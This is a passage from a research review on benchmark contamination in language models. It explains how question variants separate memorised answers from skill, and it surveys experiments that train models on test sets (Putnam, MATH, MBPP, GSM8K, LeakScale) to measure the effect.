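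A question that tests for that failure should be easier than the original, so that difficulty cannot explain a wrong answer. The cylinder question can be changed to ask for the volume *before* the radius doubled and the height tripled. The answer then appears in the question, and a model that replies with 12 times that number has matched the question to the original and missed the change in wording.

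### Which change detects which kind of memory

The table shows whether a model would fail if it had stored only what the first column lists. All the examples are changes to the cylinder question.

| Stored | Renaming ("drum" for "cylinder") | New numbers, same formula (volume 7) | New numbers, new formula (radius tripled, height doubled) | Structural change (volume before the change) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
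| Answer: 120 | Only if the memory depends on the exact wording | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Formula: 12 times the volume | Only if the memory depends on the exact wording | No | Yes | Yes |
| Method: square the radius factor, then multiply by the height factor | No | No | No | Yes, unless the model notices the change |
| Family: many exercises about resized solids | No | No | No | Only if the exercises did not include this twist |

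Most published benchmarks that change the numbers in questions mix programs from the third and fourth columns without labelling them. A good score on such a benchmark rules out stored answers, but rules out stored formulas only to the extent that its programs generate variants on which those formulas fail.

Wrong answers can reveal more than the score if the author chooses the numbers carefully. Suppose the original volume is 7, the radius triples and the height doubles. The right answer is 18 × 7 = 126. A model that replies 120 has probably recalled the old answer, and one that replies 84 has probably multiplied by the old factor of 12. If the question asks for the volume before the change, the right answer is 7, and a reply of 126 suggests that the model applied the method out of habit. If the original volume were 10, recalling the old answer and multiplying by the old factor would both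 give 120, and the evaluator could not tell which the model had done.

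## Experiments that train on the originals and test on the variants

When a released model does worse on variants than on originals, outsiders usually don't know whether it had seen the originals, and the variants may also be harder. In training experiments, researchers know the model has seen the originals because they put them in the training data themselves. Testing the model on the same variants before and after training also reduces the uncertainty about difficulty, because a hard variant or a wrong answer key affects both scores and can't explain a change between them.

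### A model trained on Putnam problems

Gulati and colleagues fine-tuned a model on original Putnam problems to imitate contamination. They used LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which keeps the model's original weights fixed and trains a small set of extra ones, and trained until convergence. They don't name the model, but its scores before fine-tuning match those of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen in their main results. They tested the fine-tuned model on the 100 problems that have variants.

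| | Originals | Variants | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 23% | 12% | 11 points |
| After training | 80% | 33% | 47 points |
| Change | +57 points | +21 points | +36 points |

After training on the original questions, the model answered four-fifths of them correctly but only a third of their variants. This 47-point difference shows that variants can expose memorisation. The variants were 11 points behind before training, so training added the other 36.

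The reasoning gap reflects little of this change. It rose only from 48% to 59% because it divides the difference by the score on the originals, which had more than tripled. From those two percentages alone, an evaluator would probably not guess that the model had trained on the test in between.

The training also nearly tripled the score on the variants, raising it by 21 points to 33%. That rise is 37% of the gain on the originals, and with 100 problems its rough 95% interval is 10 to 32 points. A contaminated model can therefore score well above its uncontaminated level on the variants too, and taking 33% as this model's real ability might overestimate it considerably.

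### Where the 21 points could come from

Of the 100 variants, 63 are renamed and keep the original answer, and 37 have new constants. Gulati and colleagues do not report results for the two kinds separately, so the combined total is consistent with very different explanations.

| Distribution of the 21 extra right answers | 63 renamed variants | 37 variants with new constants | Likely explanation |
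|---|---|---|---|
| All on renamed variants | +21 | 0 | Stored answers survived the renaming |
| Spread evenly | +13 | +8 | Stored answers, plus something more general |
| All on new constants | 0 | +21 | Formulas, methods or better general skill |

The renamed variants alone could account for the whole rise. However, renaming must have stopped the model from using some of its stored answers. The model solved 80 originals, and at least 43 of these must be among the 63 with renamed variants. If it had recognised all of these after renaming, it would have scored at least 43% on the variants instead of 33%. So it could answer at least 10 problems in their original form but not with new names and wording.

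Scoring the two groups separately, before and after training, would settle most of this. If the score on the 37 stayed the same, training would have raised the score only on the renamed variants. If it rose, stored answers could not explain the increase. Wrong answers that match the original answers would also point to recall.

A rise on the 37 would still not prove that the model had learned methods from those particular problems. Training on Putnam solutions could make a model better at Putnam problems in general, or better at presenting a final answer that the marking program can read. To measure these general gains, researchers need original problems left out of the training. *Zero Gap Is Not Restoration* (2026) describes a suitable split for GSM8K, with 660 test questions in the training data and the other 659 kept out. Its altered questions change only the wording, but the same split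 would work with new numbers.

### One solved example in the prompt

Seeing one solved instance of a template can help a model solve another, even without training. In the test by Khan and colleagues described earlier, adding a solved variant to the prompt more than doubled Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy, both on the original questions and on other variants from the same program.

The model had already solved each of these examples itself, so it could use a working method for at least one set of numbers. The example may have helped mainly by showing it which method to use.

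The gain on the originals is probably somewhat overstated. Khan and colleagues chose questions that the model had less than a 50% chance of solving in five attempts, so it would have done better on some of them on a second try anyway. The gains are unlikely to come from simply having an example, since an unrelated one slightly lowered the same model's score when Huang and colleagues tested this on other problems.

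These results matter for benchmarks that publish a new snapshot every month. An old snapshot with worked solutions contains one solved example from every template. If a model learns from these examples in training as Llama did from the prompt, its score on the next snapshot will rise. The effect may be much weaker in training, where each example is one text among billions.

### Variants as training data

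Khan and colleagues also trained on variants. They started with the base version of Llama 3.1 8B and questions from the MATH training set, with solutions written by the instruction-tuned version of the same model. They then added one generated variant for each question. They tested on MATH-500 and the November and December snapshots published by Srivastava and colleagues. The scores are for a single attempt.

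| Training questions | MATH-500 | November snapshot | December snapshot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,500 originals | 22.4% | 24.5% | 24.4% |
| 2,500 originals and 2,500 variants | 24.3% | 26.7% | 26.6% |
| 7,500 originals | 24.3% | 26.8% | 26.5% |
| 7,500 originals and 7,500 variants | 26.1% | 29.3% | 28.8% |

Adding the variants doubled the amount of training data, so part of the gain may come from having more data of any kind. In the middle rows, however, adding 2,500 variants to the smaller set helped about as much as adding 5,000 more original questions. Each gain is only about two points, and repeating the training could change it noticeably.

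The variants came from MATH's training set and the snapshots from its test set, so no test question entered the training data in this experiment. Scores on the snapshots still rose slightly more than scores on MATH-500. A developer who trains on many generated variants may therefore raise scores on parameterised questions without cheating.

A small reasoning gap no longer counts against memorisation when the training data contain instances of the tested templates. Anyone can generate such instances for the 100 school templates of Mirzadeh and colleagues or the 100 Putnam variations. A model trained on the originals and on many instances of each template could do equally well on both, and so have a reasoning gap of zero, even if it had learned only those hundred types of question. A large gap would still suggest that the model had memorised the originals.

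Spiesberger and colleagues fine-tuned Olmo 3 on half of MBPP, a set of programming questions, once with exact copies of the questions and once with rewritten versions. They then tested it on the original questions in both halves.

| Training data | Half used in training | Half left out |
|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | – | 46.4% |
| Exact copies | 63.0% | 48.8% |
| Rewritten versions | 55.1% | 53.6% |

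Training on exact copies left a 14-point difference between the halves, which a comparison of seen and unseen questions would detect. Training on the rewritten versions raised both scores but left a difference of 1.5 points. Some of that improvement was real programming skill, since the score on HumanEval, a separate benchmark, rose from 55.3% to 67.0%. On a benchmark of logic puzzles, however, training on heavily rewritten versions lowered accuracy on both halves by more than eight points.

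*DVD* (2026) calls training on equivalent versions of test questions "variant contamination", and its benchmark tests whether detection methods can identify it. GPT-4o wrote variants of questions from Omni-Math (olympiad mathematics) and SuperGPQA (graduate-level exams) and filtered them for quality. The variants were then added to the training data.

### The MATH test set at known doses

Fine-tuning concentrates a model's training on the leaked questions, whereas in an ordinary leak they are a tiny part of the training text. Schaeffer and colleagues came closer to an ordinary leak by training small models (34 million to 344 million parameters) from scratch on web text mixed with between 0 and 3,162 copies of the MATH test set. They used less web text when they added more copies, so the total amount of training for each model size stayed the same.

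With up to about 10 copies, the models scored close to the uncontaminated ones. With around 100 copies, their scores on the original questions jumped to near the maximum. But when the researchers changed either the numbers or the wording, accuracy was between 0.00% and 0.04%, or at most 2 of the 5,000 questions. The uncontaminated models did no better on these changed questions.

This is the clearest demonstration that changing the numbers can expose stored answers. In the Putnam run, by contrast, scores on the variants rose by 21 points. The most likely reason for the difference is that the small models could not do competition mathematics at all, so they could not adapt a solution to new numbers, while the Putnam model could already solve some of the problems.

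Accuracy near zero can also hide learning. Schaeffer and colleagues therefore fine-tuned the contaminated models on MATH's training set and measured the loss, which is higher when a model assigns a lower probability to the correct solution. For models that had seen more than 10 copies of the test set, fine-tuning raised the loss on the original test questions. Yet in 14 of 17 conditions it lowered the loss on questions with new numbers. The models were forgetting the test while getting slightly better at the subject, so a fall in the test score did not necessarily mean that they had become worse at mathematics.

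The gap between originals and variants also depends on the temperature, a setting that controls how often a model picks a less likely next word. At low temperatures, the contaminated models could reproduce long memorised solutions. At a temperature of 1, a single unlikely word could divert them from the memorised text, and the score of heavily contaminated models fell by a factor of up to 40, to the level of uncontaminated ones. An evaluator who used that temperature would have found almost no gap, although the training data were the same.

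### A leak that fades and returns

Kocyigit and Yildirim (2026), in *The Impact of Post-training on Data Contamination*, used larger models and exposed them to the test questions much less. They took Qwen2.5 and Gemma 3 models with 0.5 to 4 billion parameters and trained them on another 25 billion tokens (words or parts of words). For one version of each model, the first 2 billion of these tokens included five copies of the GSM8K test set. A clean version had the same training without the test questions.

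The contaminated model's score jumped when it was trained on the test questions, then fell back to about the clean model's level as training continued. After both models were trained on GSM8K's separate training set, which contains no test questions, the contaminated model scored higher again, by 2 to 4 points in most cases. Testing the model before this later training would have missed the leak, so evaluators should test the finished model.

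The effect of contamination on altered questions depended on the type of later training. After supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate worked solutions, the contaminated models had an advantage on GSM8K but almost none on GSMPlus, a set of altered GSM8K questions. After reinforcement learning, in which a model tries its own solutions and is rewarded for correct answers, they did better on both sets.

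Kocyigit and Yildirim treat GSMPlus as uncontaminated, so they interpret the gain on it as a more general improvement. But its questions come from GSM8K, so the models may have used the leaked questions to solve altered versions of them. The programming results are better evidence of general improvement, because reinforcement learning also gave the contaminated models an advantage on HumanEval, which is not derived from the leaked MBPP questions.

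The differences are small for a test of this size. By the paper's formula, the difference between two models that each score about 50% on GSM8K's 1,319 test questions has a margin of error of 3.8 points. The true margin is probably narrower because both models answered the same questions, but the formula also doesn't account for variation between training runs, which would widen it.

### Answers that a model can only recall

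Singh (2026), in *LeakScale*, avoided the problem of separating memory from skill by writing 2,048 programming tasks that nobody can solve by reasoning. A task might be to keep all records whose value is at least a certain threshold, which could be 3, 5, 7 or 9. Each task includes a key, and the right threshold is the one randomly assigned to that key. A model that has never seen the assignment can only guess, and will be right 25% of the time.

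Singh used Mistral 7B and Gemma 4 31B, and trained two sets of extra weights for each model and programming language, one on the assignments for half the tasks and the other on the rest. Every task therefore has one score from a version of the model that had seen its answer and one from a version that had not, so differences in difficulty cancel out. Each answer appeared 32 times in each of two formats.

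| Model and language | Gain on exact tasks | Gain on paraphrases | Gain with renamed data fields |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, SQL | 3.22 points | 3.21 points | 3.28 points |
| Mistral 7B, Python | 7.20 points | 7.50 points | 2.80 points |
| Gemma 4 31B, SQL | 10.66 points | 10.31 points | 5.60 points |
| Gemma 4 31B, Python | 4.26 points | 4.09 points | 4.51 points |

All 12 gains were statistically significant. Paraphrasing removed almost none of the effect, but renaming the data fields removed about half of it in two of the four cases. These results support the view that renaming is an unreliable test for stored answers.

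But the key stayed the same in every version, as if each renamed Putnam problem still had its year and problem number printed above it. This makes recall much easier than with an ordinary benchmark question. The answer also stayed the same, so the experiment can't show how well new numbers would work.

The size of the gains also depends on Singh's settings. The extra weights were applied at only 28% to 44% of full strength, and the temperature was 0.7 or 1.8. The experiment shows that exposure raised the scores, but it doesn't estimate how much a real leak would raise them.

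### Small models, heavy doses and few runs

The models that could recite MATH were far too small to solve it, and Singh's tasks could not be solved by reasoning. Neither experiment therefore tests a model that could have solved many of the leaked questions without the leak. Such a model has less to gain from stored answers, but it may be much better at applying a leaked solution to new numbers. If so, its scores on the originals and the variants would rise together, and comparing them would detect less of the leak.

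Most of the experiments exposed the models heavily to the test questions. In Schaeffer and colleagues' experiments, 100 copies of the MATH test set made up about 2% of all the training text for the largest model and about 20% for the smallest. Spiesberger and colleagues tried to match the rate of near-copies they had found in real training data by including four rewritten versions of each MuSR question among 10,000 examples. This raised accuracy on questions left out of the training by 10 to 11 points compared with clean training. But the models went through the data ten times, so they were trained on versions of each question 40 times. Olmo 3 showed no difference after five passes, and part of the later difference arose because the model trained on clean data got worse.

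Schaeffer and colleagues trained only one model for each combination of size and dose, and Singh trained each set of extra weights only once. Singh's narrow confidence intervals therefore measure variation between tasks, not between repeated training runs. The Putnam result comes from one unnamed model and 100 problems.

None of these experiments combines a light dose of training on the originals, a model that can already solve some of the questions, variants with new numbers, and a control group of originals left out of the training. Researchers could run such an experiment with the Putnam scripts by training on half of the 37 problems that have new constants, but they would need more such problems to detect anything but a very large effect.
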